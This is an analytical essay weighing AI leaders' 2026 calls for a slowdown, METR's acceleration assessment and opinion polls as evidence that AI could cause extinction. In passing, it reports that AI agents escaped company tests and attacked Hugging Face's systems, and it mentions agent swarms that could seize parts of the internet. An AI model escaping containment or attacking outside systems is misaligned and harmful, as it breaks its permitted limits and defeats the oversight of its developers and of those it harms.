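Others in the industry disagreed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, reports that Meta's chief executive trusted market forces and competition to make companies keep their models safe. Zuckerberg thought each company should handle safety itself, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, had said that developers should "run as fast as they can". Huang thought existing laws already hold companies responsible, according to Caparroz (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg e Jensen Huang se juntam contra a pausa*. Within 26 minutes, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya had accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate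 power in Anthropic.

The three men in the table agreed with a policy, but none of them said in those short posts how likely a catastrophe is. Amodei does list loss of control among the risks, but even his example, a takeover of the internet, falls well short of extinction. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had all signed the extinction statement in 2023. A reader who counted their signatures then has already counted their opinion of the risk claim, and learned in September mainly that they now wanted to slow down. Hubinger's figure is much more directly relevant to the risk claim.

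### Did the others follow Amodei?

Musk and Altman both named Amodei, so they knew what he had said. A three-word endorsement within an hour is what an information cascade would look like, where people agree regardless of their own information.

But most of them had said similar things before. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that in early June Anthropic had called for slowing or suspending development, and that in late July Altman said developers might have to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up. In between, Hassabis proposed an American standards body, modelled on FINRA, which oversees Wall Street brokers, that could slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). Only days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI published a long statement supporting common rules on when development should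 slow or stop. These statements might still be a slower cascade that began with Anthropic in June. But Altman wrote about the underlying fear in 2015 and Musk spoke about it in 2017, before Anthropic was founded in 2021.

The same history made the September endorsements easy to predict, so they add little new evidence. Suppose that, after his July remarks, Altman was 95 percent likely to endorse an essay like Amodei's if the risk claim is true and 90 percent likely if it is false. His endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, which would raise a reader's confidence in the claim from 25 percent to 26 percent. Stronger evidence that Altman had already made up his own mind would mean that his September post adds even less to what he had said before.

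Zuckerberg's dissent does not fit a cascade well. He had seen four of the industry's best-known leaders agree and still refused to join them. In the simple model, only someone with strong contrary information would do that. But the model assumes that people care only about being right, which is doubtful for anyone who runs a company.

By 30 November Altman and Amodei had different remedies, which is also evidence against copying. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, compares the essays they published that day. Amodei worried more about how fast AI advances, while Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted limits on how much smarter than people it becomes.

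The best evidence for a cascade would be private messages in which Altman or Hassabis admitted to having seen nothing alarming but thought that Amodei must have. It would also suggest a cascade if one prominent leader changed sides over minor good news and the rest followed within days.

### What the leaders could see

Alternatively, each leader may have had private evidence of something worrying inside his own company, and Amodei's essay may have given them all an occasion to speak up.

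Amodei's two reasons differ in how much they rest on public evidence. The attack on Hugging Face was public knowledge by September, because OpenAI had disclosed it and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had published an investigation in August. Amodei links to that investigation when he describes how the agents behaved, so his description is not independent of METR's. Leaders who cite the attack are at best adding their own interpretations of the same evidence. The acceleration of research inside Anthropic was much closer to a private signal, since outsiders could not measure it. Amodei writes that other companies had described the same trend, which would count as several signals if each company saw it in its own work.

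Coxon also had inside knowledge, but it is easy to count it twice. His most alarming claim was that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This reports his colleagues' opinions, and Hubinger is one of those colleagues. When Coxon argued that AI systems would soon be superhuman, he cited progress that "we have all witnessed", which is shared evidence again. He could, however, describe from his own experience how the companies behave under pressure.

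If private signals explain the worry, people with access to the most advanced unreleased systems should be the most worried. This roughly fits what happened in September, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wanted to slow down, while the dissenters ran a company with less advanced models and a company that mainly sells chips. But the leading companies also have the most to gain from a slowdown that preserves everyone's position, so self-interest would produce the same pattern.

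A forecast that outsiders can check would be more useful. Amodei's window of 6 to 12 months runs from March to September 2027. If agents become able to seize large parts of the internet in that time, he had probably seen something that others had not. This test is imperfect, because he wrote only that a swarm "could be capable" of it, and better safeguards might prevent an attack.

### What the leaders stood to gain

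Critics thought the warnings were strategic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, claimed that its potential market was worth $30 trillion, and had just had two profitable quarters in a row. Amodei also wanted a waiver from American antitrust law so that rivals could coordinate, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Musk had a commercial tie to Amodei because Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centers. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) mentions an older complaint that companies talk about threats to humanity to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon insisted that his own fears were not a "marketing stunt".

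All of this shows that the leaders had a motive to give these warnings. To explain the warnings by that motive alone, a critic also has to assume that the leaders would have given them even if they had thought the danger was small. Anthropic would be about to sell shares, and would prefer its rivals to slow down, whether or not AI is dangerous. Karpf's complaint could be right even if the danger is real, because he mainly objects to letting the industry police itself.

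Internal plans that treated the essay as publicity would support the strategic explanation. So would lobbying for rules that burden only smaller competitors, or a leader dropping the subject as soon as a slowdown began to cost money. Costly steps that rivals do not match would count against it. More than one explanation can be true. Altman may have seen worrying results, been reassured by Amodei's essay that he was not alone, and wanted OpenAI to look no less careful than Anthropic.

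### Statements against interest

People usually give more weight to a statement that hurts the person who makes it. American federal courts apply similar reasoning when they admit certain second-hand statements so damaging to the speaker's finances that a reasonable person would not have made them without believing them.

The rule is about sincerity, so its use is limited. Suppose a company leader comes to believe in the danger with probability 0.6 if the risk claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, and half of those who believe in it say so publicly. How strongly a warning supports the risk claim then depends on what share of leaders who don't believe in the danger would warn of it anyway.

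| Share of unbelieving leaders who warn anyway | Chance of a warning if the claim is true | Chance of a warning if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| 10% | 34% | 18% | 1.9 |
| 25% | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 |

Fewer leaders give a warning insincerely when it harms their own interests, so a higher row of the table applies. But however great the harm, the ratio can't exceed 3, the value for a leader's sincere belief, because even a leader who ruins himself to give a warning may be mistaken.

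Coxon's statement is the one most plausibly made against his own interest. He left a career at 27, just as both of his former employers were preparing to sell shares to the public. He gained a vast audience, but he very likely meant what he wrote. Hubinger's statement is harder to classify. Saying publicly that his employer had no plan must have been uncomfortable, but he kept his job, and Anthropic has always presented itself as the company that is frank about danger.

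Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown was not clearly against his interest, as he says himself. If companies pace themselves together, he writes, they can do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In September he committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, which was to let in evaluators. He went further on 30 November. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still rejects a full pause and thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small. Six weeks is a significant delay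 in such a fast race, but a modest one for a company that believes what Hubinger believes.

OpenAI made comparable sacrifices. In August it said it would slow work on its newest model because of concerns about cybersecurity, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that it put off going public that year while its safety efforts continued. A company might also delay going public for other reasons, such as a poor market, which weakens the delay as evidence of sincerity.

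During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had escaped from tests and got into real computer systems. These were probably the companies' most damaging statements. They were embarrassing and, unlike "Dario is right", contained facts that other people can examine. The admission may have harmed OpenAI less than it seems, since Hugging Face could have revealed the attack anyway.

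### An evaluator with its own access

METR provided a check on one of Amodei's reasons. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR used internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up likely came from AI's help with the research.

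ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. The finding is narrower than the headline suggests. Progress on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a clear test of success, may be faster than progress on vaguer ones, such as deciding which research is worth doing. METR also did not measure how likely anyone is to lose control of the systems.

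Faster progress can still affect a reader's estimate of the danger. In the panel of experts described earlier, the median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Ignoring the possibilities in between, someone who accepted those medians and thought rapid progress was 30 percent likely would put the overall chance at 4.4 percent. If METR's finding led them to raise the likelihood of rapid progress to 50 percent, the overall chance would become 6 percent. That change is worthwhile, but most of it depends on the panel's judgement about how speed affects risk, which METR did not test.

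METR's agreement with Amodei about the acceleration is stronger evidence than Musk's because METR examined the data and could have reached a different conclusion. It disagreed with Anthropic on a related point, concluding that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But METR relied on Anthropic's own records, so its assessment was not fully independent, and any flaw in those records would mislead both organizations.

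Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR's staff saw that evidence and took it into account in their estimate, but outsiders can't check how, so they have to trust METR's opinion instead of getting a second reading of the evidence. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but a company with something to hide would have given the same one, and readers can't tell whether the redacted evidence would have made them more or less worried. They can reasonably treat the doubling as a good estimate, but should hesitate to draw more precise conclusions from it.

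The finding is some evidence that Amodei was reporting a private signal, since the acceleration he described was real. Critics could also fairly object that the company that had called for a slowdown was speeding up. Amodei broke no commitment, because he had not promised in September to slow down alone. But a reader who took his essay as a sign that Anthropic had already changed course would have been wrong.

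### Trump and Burnham

Politicians seldom have their own data on advanced AI. When they warn about it, they may be responding to new evidence, repeating experts who have briefed them, or telling voters what they want to hear. Some say where their concern comes from. Senator Bernie Sanders backed Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development because, he said, "the very people building this technology" admit it could threaten humanity's future. His warning isn't additional evidence for someone who has already heard those people, though their admission may be a sensible basis for a law.

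Donald Trump at first dismissed the danger. On 13 September he told reporters that "very negative forces" were raising things that "won't happen", and the next day he called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). His tone then softened. On 4 October he announced an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence, and in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

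The change is smaller than the word "hoax" suggests. Trump had already said on 13 September that "we could put guardrails", in the same answer in which he dismissed the fears. That month the White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would make little sense if it considered the risk a hoax. His officials may have taken the risk more seriously than he did in public, or he may have been dismissing only the most extreme fears.

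New evidence could explain Trump's softer tone. A task force under the head of intelligence would have access to classified material, and a president who had seen something alarming would have reason to create one. But Trump could equally have been listening to the company leaders who had just spoken out, and then his shift would only repeat theirs. He could also have been responding to voters, because the softer remarks came around the November congressional elections and the firm rejection of regulation came afterward. A few remarks aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. If Trump had named an incident or a test that changed his mind, readers could weigh that instead of his tone.

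Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, made a much stronger statement on 30 November, calling for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, he warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. He said Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek an international agreement in 2027.

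The tipping point is the recursive self-improvement that Amodei had put first among his reasons in September. Burnham spoke on the same day that Amodei published his second essay and Altman wrote that people must "remain in control of the future". The three did not necessarily draw on one source, because people could easily arrive at a phrase as natural as "humans must stay in control" separately, unlike the slogan about apples in the Alar broadcast. The shared date may also be partly a coincidence, or it may reflect an anniversary, as ChatGPT had come out exactly four years earlier.

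Burnham could have had better evidence than most politicians, because Britain has a government institute that tests advanced AI systems. If its unpublished results prompted his warning, the warning hints at what they contain and deserves substantial weight. It deserves almost none as evidence if he had been reading the same essays as everyone else, however important it is as policy. Public opinion might explain the timing in either case. The institute's test results would show which explanation is closer to the truth. Knowing when the warning was prompted would also help, because one that closely followed a worrying test would be more informative than one that followed a worrying poll.

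### Dismissals need the same scrutiny

A reader who discounts Amodei's warning because his company might profit from it should also discount Huang's opposition, because faster AI development sells more chips. Suppose the head of a chip company would oppose a slowdown with probability 0.9 if the risk claim is true and 0.95 if it is false. That opposition would lower a reader's confidence in the claim only from 25 percent to 24 percent. An unexpected call for a slowdown from the same person would be twice as likely if the claim is true (0.1 versus 0.05), so it should raise the reader's confidence from 25 percent to 40 percent.

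Zuckerberg's position also suited Meta, since a company that is behind can't catch up if everyone agrees to slow down. Meta's leaders may sincerely believe that competition produces safe products, and Anthropic's may sincerely disagree.

Zuckerberg argued that markets would make companies keep AI safe, and Huang that the law already holds them responsible. Both arguments are about who should deal with a danger, which is a further reason not to treat the two men as witnesses against the risk claim. Someone who thought the danger was grave could accept either argument, although it is hard to see how a court would hold a company responsible for human extinction. Trump did deny the danger itself, but the reason he gave reporters for resisting a slowdown was that "whoever wins AI wins". That gives him a reason to want the warnings to be false, whether or not they are true.

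Dismissals can be second-hand too. Politicians hear from chipmakers and investors as well as from safety researchers, and a president who calls the danger a hoax may be repeating a chipmaker or investor. People have claimed for years that the warnings are marketing, and repeating that claim adds no evidence either. A sceptic adds something new by explaining, for example, why the agents that attacked Hugging Face would not become more dangerous as they became more capable. That explanation would deserve the same attention whether it came from Huang or a graduate student.

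## What opinion polls on AI risk track

Pollsters seldom ask for an explanation like that and instead have people choose an answer from a short list. Such an answer can confirm expert worry only if it is about the same danger, and much of what the public tells pollsters about AI is about something else.

In 2024, the Pew Research Center put the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found among the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. The table combines figures from *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) and its chapter *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025).

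| | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| Highly concerned about AI eliminating jobs | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about loss of human connection | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |

None of these worries is about extinction. The public and the experts agree about errors and bias, but they differ widely on jobs, and the experts are much more optimistic overall. If the public simply followed these experts, it would be less worried than it is. It could still be following other experts, such as the worried ones who appear in the news.

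The public's pessimism about jobs also varies by occupation. Only 33 percent of the public expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers over the next 20 years, compared with 62 percent of experts, but the public was more pessimistic than the experts about musicians, teachers and doctors. These seem to be people's own guesses, though they may not be accurate.

Even people who fear for humanity's survival often worry about other people using AI to do harm. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73 percent of Americans were concerned about human survival. When asked to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents. Even if everyone in that 33 percent was also concerned about survival, they would make up less than half of the 73 percent. Extinction through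 an AI-designed weapon would still make the risk claim true, but the public's main fear differs from the one Hubinger or Hinton usually describes.

### What people can see for themselves

Ordinary people have private signals about everyday harms from AI but not about extinction, because nobody has been able to observe how often superintelligent systems escape control. Wrong answers are the clearest case of an everyday harm. Suppose one chatbot gets one answer in ten wrong and another gets one in a hundred wrong. Someone who checks 20 answers will catch at least one mistake 88 percent of the time with the first chatbot and 18 percent of the time with the second. One user's report of a mistake therefore has a likelihood ratio of nearly 5 in favour of the chatbot being the worse one, and reports from two users who checked different answers have a combined ratio of about 23.

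Americans have had many chances to check how reliable AI is. According to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who used AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37 percent in April 2025 to 51 percent in March 2026, but the share who thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time stayed at about one in five. Some of this distrust would probably persist no matter how well AI performed. When asked in the same March interviews about an AI tool that had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, most people still wanted a human involved (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

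Jobs are a mixed case. In March, 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 percent of workers were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete. These views are compatible, since a technology can destroy many jobs and spare most workers. But people have first-hand evidence mainly about their own work, so the 70 percent can't be a count of people who have watched AI take over what they do. The 30 percent, up from 21 percent a year earlier, is closer to such a count.

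*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in June 2026, while the share among people over 65 was 59 percent both times. The share of under-30s who expected fewer jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent. Many people that age are looking for their first proper job, so they could be reporting what they have found, and may have noticed the change before older people did. They could also be reading more headlines about AI and jobs.

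Heavy users of AI provide another test, because they have the most first-hand experience. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the share of each group who expected AI to have a negative impact over the next ten years:

| Negative impact on | Never used AI in the past month | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
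| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 57% | 50% | 49% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

The first row doesn't show that using AI reassures people, because people who dislike AI are less likely to use it. In the last two rows, heavy users expect as much damage to jobs and privacy as people who avoid AI, even though they view AI much more favorably in general. Their concerns deserve some extra weight for the same reason that a company leader's statement against interest does.

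Using AI does not seem to teach people much about how it works. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 82 percent of daily users said they understood the basics. But when asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they got 49 percent right, compared with 48 percent for all respondents. A person can know from experience that a chatbot makes things up and still have no idea whether later systems could escape human control.

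### How the question changes the answer

Polls about human survival have produced figures from 27 to 73 percent. Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discusses the poll with the lowest figure, a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument. Landymore (2026), *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports a Politico poll of over 2,000 adults. The table adds two polls by the polling company YouGov.

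| Poll | Interviews | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 7–11 April 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| YouGov | March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | Likely that AI will make humanity extinct | 27% |
| Politico | September 2026 | At least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds |
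| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |

A person who sees a 20 percent chance of disaster could truthfully answer "unlikely" in June and "moderate" in September, so the more than twofold difference between The Argument's figure and Politico's need not mean that fear of extinction grew in those three months. Quinnipiac's wording allows for even lower estimates. A researcher who gives the median estimate of 5 percent can be very concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, and so can someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand.

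People also readily say they are "concerned." In April 2023 YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction, and 25 percent of people were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion. One in ten were concerned about all nine causes. AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (both 66 percent), a pandemic (53 percent) and climate change (52 percent). YouGov's 2025 poll *Artificial Intelligence* instead let people choose up to three of the most likely causes, and only 26 percent chose a pandemic and 34 percent chose climate change.

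Naming a possible cause of extinction creates some of the concern that polls measure. Before the 2023 poll had mentioned any cause, 43 percent of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race. A few questions later, 46 percent were concerned that AI would cause it, although anyone who fears extinction by AI should also fear extinction. AI researchers made the same kind of mistake in the 2023 expert survey.

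Campaign groups can choose questions that almost anybody would answer their way. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", giving weapons and blackmail as examples, and 63 percent of adults said yes. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm if developed without proper safeguards. Someone who rejects the risk claim could agree with both statements, the first because criminals misuse most tools and the second because they expect developers to use proper safeguards.

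Loaded wording seems to affect people's answers much less than the subject of the question does, at least on policy. YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in AI development. Support was 57 percent when the question included no arguments, 61 percent when it mentioned technology leaders' fears, and 60 percent when it also included a reply from critics.

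Pollsters could learn more by letting people answer in their own words, as O'Donovan and colleagues did with AI researchers. When Pew asked Americans in 2021 why AI concerned them, job losses were among the top reasons. An open question about awareness, such as "What have you heard about the dangers of AI, and where?", would be even more useful, because it would help separate people relaying a warning ("a man from Anthropic quit") from people with a private signal ("our support team is half the size it was").

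How highly people rank AI among political issues roughly indicates how much their stated fears matter to them. In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but 25 percent thought so and did not rank AI among their top two issues, which leaves about 2 percent who did both. So about 7 percent of those who expect extinction rank AI as a top-two issue, hardly more than the 6 percent of all voters who do. They may think that no politician can do anything about extinction or that it is centuries away, but many probably agreed with a frightening statement and thought no more about it.

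### Before or after 12 September

A poll published in the autumn of 2026 may record opinions from before the September warnings. Pew published *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact on jobs* on 16 September, four days after Amodei's essay, but the interviews took place in June.

Roser restricted his comparison to five surveys with random samples, because polls that anyone can sign up for can go badly wrong. One of those found that 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed the Holocaust was a myth, whereas Pew found 3 percent in a random sample. (The YouGov and Rutgers figures here come from samples that were not random, so small differences in them mean little.) Here are the answers from four of Roser's five surveys, including the one described in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026):

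| Survey | Interviews in 2026 | Negative about AI | In between | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 55% | Not offered | 34% |
| Gallup | 4–11 May | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Pew | 22–28 June | 52% | 37% | 9% |

In four surveys, negative answers outnumber positive ones by between 1.6 to 1 and nearly 6 to 1, depending on the question. All four came before the September warnings, so the warnings can't explain the public's dislike of AI. Ipsos carried out a fifth survey on 9–13 October, after the warnings, in which 17 percent called AI extremely bad for society and 2 percent called it extremely good.

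Politico published its poll on 16 September, so some or all of its interviews may have come before the essay. Quinnipiac released its March poll a week after the interviews ended. If it followed roughly the same schedule in September, the 73 percent figure dates from after the warnings. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from 18 September, found that most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported on 8 October that 64 percent of people in an AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast. But a single poll taken after an event can't show how much the event changed opinion.

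Longer trends are more helpful. In Pew's surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI was 37 percent in 2021, 38 percent in 2022 and 52 percent in 2023, and it has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. The jump came when ChatGPT was new and two open letters about the dangers of AI were in the news, so it could reflect people's own experience, the letters, or both. The plateau is further evidence that repeated warnings don't raise concern by themselves.

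In Gallup's polls, the share of respondents who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026, which also doesn't fit a steady spread of concern. YouGov (2025) reported that concern about extinction had risen since March of that year, so that concern may have followed a different path.

Pew's flat total also hides large movements in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose 13 points among people under 30 and fell 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Something similar happened between the political parties.

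### Why liberals and conservatives moved apart

In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* later reported 61 and 44 percent. The later interviews may have taken place before or after 12 September, but the parties had begun to diverge long before then. The Pew Research Center (2025) found that the share of Democrats more concerned than excited about AI had grown from 31 percent in 2021 to 51 percent in 2025, while the Republican share had fallen 9 points since 2023.

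AI is equally dangerous for both camps, so if people were responding only to facts about it, their opinions should have moved in the same direction, unless one side was seeing facts that the other missed. In the Annenberg survey, 48 percent of Democrats had heard a great deal or a lot about AI, compared with 36 percent of Republicans. This difference in exposure is too small to explain YouGov's 17-point gap, because even if everyone who had heard a lot was concerned and nobody else was, the gap would be only 12 points. The comparison is rough, since liberals and Democrats are not quite the same people. What people hear may matter more than how much they hear, since the two camps watch different channels.

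Another possibility is that people take cues from their party. Trump's government promoted AI from the start of 2025, and confidence in AI then rose among Republicans and fell among Democrats. In late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans told the Rutgers researchers they were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By July 2026, 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans were confident, while overall confidence had barely changed. It is hard to think of any discovery about AI that would lower Democrats' confidence by 12 points and raise Republicans' by 11.

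Cues can't fully explain these opinions, though. The administration opposes strict regulation, but 57 percent of Republicans want it, as do 62 percent of Democrats. The parties may instead differ in whom they trust. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Democrats and Republicans had much the same opinion of AI companies in 2024 and have since diverged. In 2024, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that by February 2026, after the presidency had changed hands, more Democrats than Republicans doubted this.

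A Democrat who has become more worried about AI because companies close to Trump control it has some reason to be, since who controls a technology is relevant to how people will use it. But who controls AI now is much less relevant to whether anyone could control a superintelligent system, which is the question experts are known for being pessimistic about.

The gap between the parties also depends on the question. In Politico's poll, 70 percent of Harris voters and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI would destroy humanity, and equal shares of both groups were among the 17 percent who were "almost certain". But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews on 18–21 September, found that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Perhaps "AI risks"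 makes people think of companies, jobs and data centers, on which the parties have taken sides, while the destruction of humanity is not yet a party issue.

At most about half of the liberals' 19-point rise could be a response to evidence that both camps noticed, under either of two assumptions about party politics. If politics affected only liberals, their figure would have fallen by one point without it, as the conservatives' did. If politics pushed the camps apart equally, as the Rutgers figures suggest, it added 10 points to the liberals' change and took 10 from the conservatives'. The shared change is then the average of +19 and −1, or 9 points, which could equally be the result of diffusion that reached everyone.

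### Concern without trust

People who worry about AI are not simply taking the word of the executives who warn about it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the same poll, 73 percent were concerned about human survival, so at least 47 percent were both concerned and distrustful.

This rules out only the simplest kind of deference. Hinton and Bengio don't run AI companies, and someone who distrusts Altman may still believe them. People can also believe an admission from somebody they distrust, as a jury believes a confession. In the Politico poll, only 26 percent of respondents thought the AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt, and Landymore concludes from the poll that the public is "buying what AI leaders are saying".

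Distrust may even be a source of the concern. If so, people's agreement would be less informative, just as jurors' agreement is less informative when sunny weather makes them all lenient.

A second piece of evidence against deference is that one of Quinnipiac's figures hardly changed after Coxon's resignation and the calls for a slowdown. In March, 55 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, 53 percent did, a difference too small to distinguish from no change in samples of this size. The share had risen by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, so people's answers to this question can change. Several weeks of alarming news apparently did not make people gloomier about AI in general.

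But the warnings were about catastrophe, and a sensible person could take them seriously without changing their opinion of chatbots. To find out whether the public deferred to the experts on extinction, a pollster would need to have asked an identically worded question about human survival before and after 12 September. The unchanged answer does show that people keep their opinions of chatbots separate from their views on catastrophe, which counts against using one to measure the other.

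Opinion can change quickly on issues that affect people locally. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in the spring and summer of 2026. Over those four months, opposition to new data centers in their area rose from 49 to 61 percent, while the share who expected AI to be bad for the country did not change significantly.

### Films, and incidents that everyone heard about

The public had heard of murderous machines long before any AI researcher signed an open letter. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), robots wipe out almost all of humanity. *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and *The Terminator* (1984) brought similar ideas to huge audiences. Writers use such plots because they make good stories, and they would do so whether or not the risk claim is true. Any concern that comes from these stories therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

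Researchers grew up with the same films as the public, so fiction could be a common cause of expert worry and public concern. Experts also influenced fiction. The mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 about machines designing ever better machines, advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, so someone whose fear comes from that film may have picked up an expert's idea indirectly.

YouGov's question about aliens gives a rough estimate of how much concern fiction alone can produce. Films about alien invasion are at least as common as films about rogue machines, but hardly any scientists campaign about the danger of an invasion. In April 2023, 25 percent of people were concerned about extinction by aliens and 46 percent about extinction by AI. If fiction accounts for roughly 25 points of the concern about AI, about 20 points had another source. ChatGPT and the first open letter, published in March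 2023, are possible sources. The extinction statement appeared a month after the poll, so it can't have contributed.

The same poll found that 60 percent of adults under 30 feared extinction by AI, twice the share among people over 65. The age gap was about as large for alien invasion and asteroids, so it may not reflect a better understanding of AI among the young. People who often used AI tools were also more concerned than those who never did (63 and 37 percent), which may partly reflect their age. Fiction does little to explain what has happened since 2023, because the old films were available throughout, to both liberals and conservatives.

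Incidents could better explain recent changes in public concern. A person who read about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and concluded that more capable agents would be harder to contain was assessing the experts' evidence for themselves, while someone who saw only a headline about "rogue AI" was not. Quinnipiac's and CBS News's respondents probably include both kinds of people, and a poll could distinguish them by asking respondents to describe what the agents did.

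### Which answers carry evidence

Public concern is strong evidence that AI systems give people wrong information. Millions of users have been able to catch mistakes independently, and they would catch far fewer if the systems were reliable. Seventy percent of experts share this concern, so in this case public opinion does confirm an expert worry.

The share of workers who fear for their own jobs, and especially its rise from 21 to 30 percent, is the useful figure for judging whether AI is putting people out of work. The 70 percent (Quinnipiac) or 79 percent (Gallup) who expect fewer jobs nationally are making a forecast, mostly from the same news as everybody else. Many experts disagree with that forecast, so it can't confirm their opinion even if it turns out to be right.

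Distrust of AI companies is some evidence that they shouldn't manage the risks alone. In Pew's 2024 survey, before the parties diverged, 60 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. So did 55 percent of the experts overall and 39 percent of the experts who worked in private business. These groups differ in politics, knowledge and interests, so a single bias is less likely to explain their agreement. Their agreement supports outside supervision of the companies whether or not the risk claim is true.

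The headline percentages are close to useless as evidence about the risk claim itself. Suppose that 5 percent of the public has examined the evidence carefully and would be concerned with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, while 72 percent of everyone else would be concerned in either case. The poll would then show 72.4 percent concerned if the claim is true and 70.4 percent if it is false. To use that difference, a reader would need to know the uninformed majority's level of concern almost exactly, and a change in the question's wording can shift that level by far more than two points.

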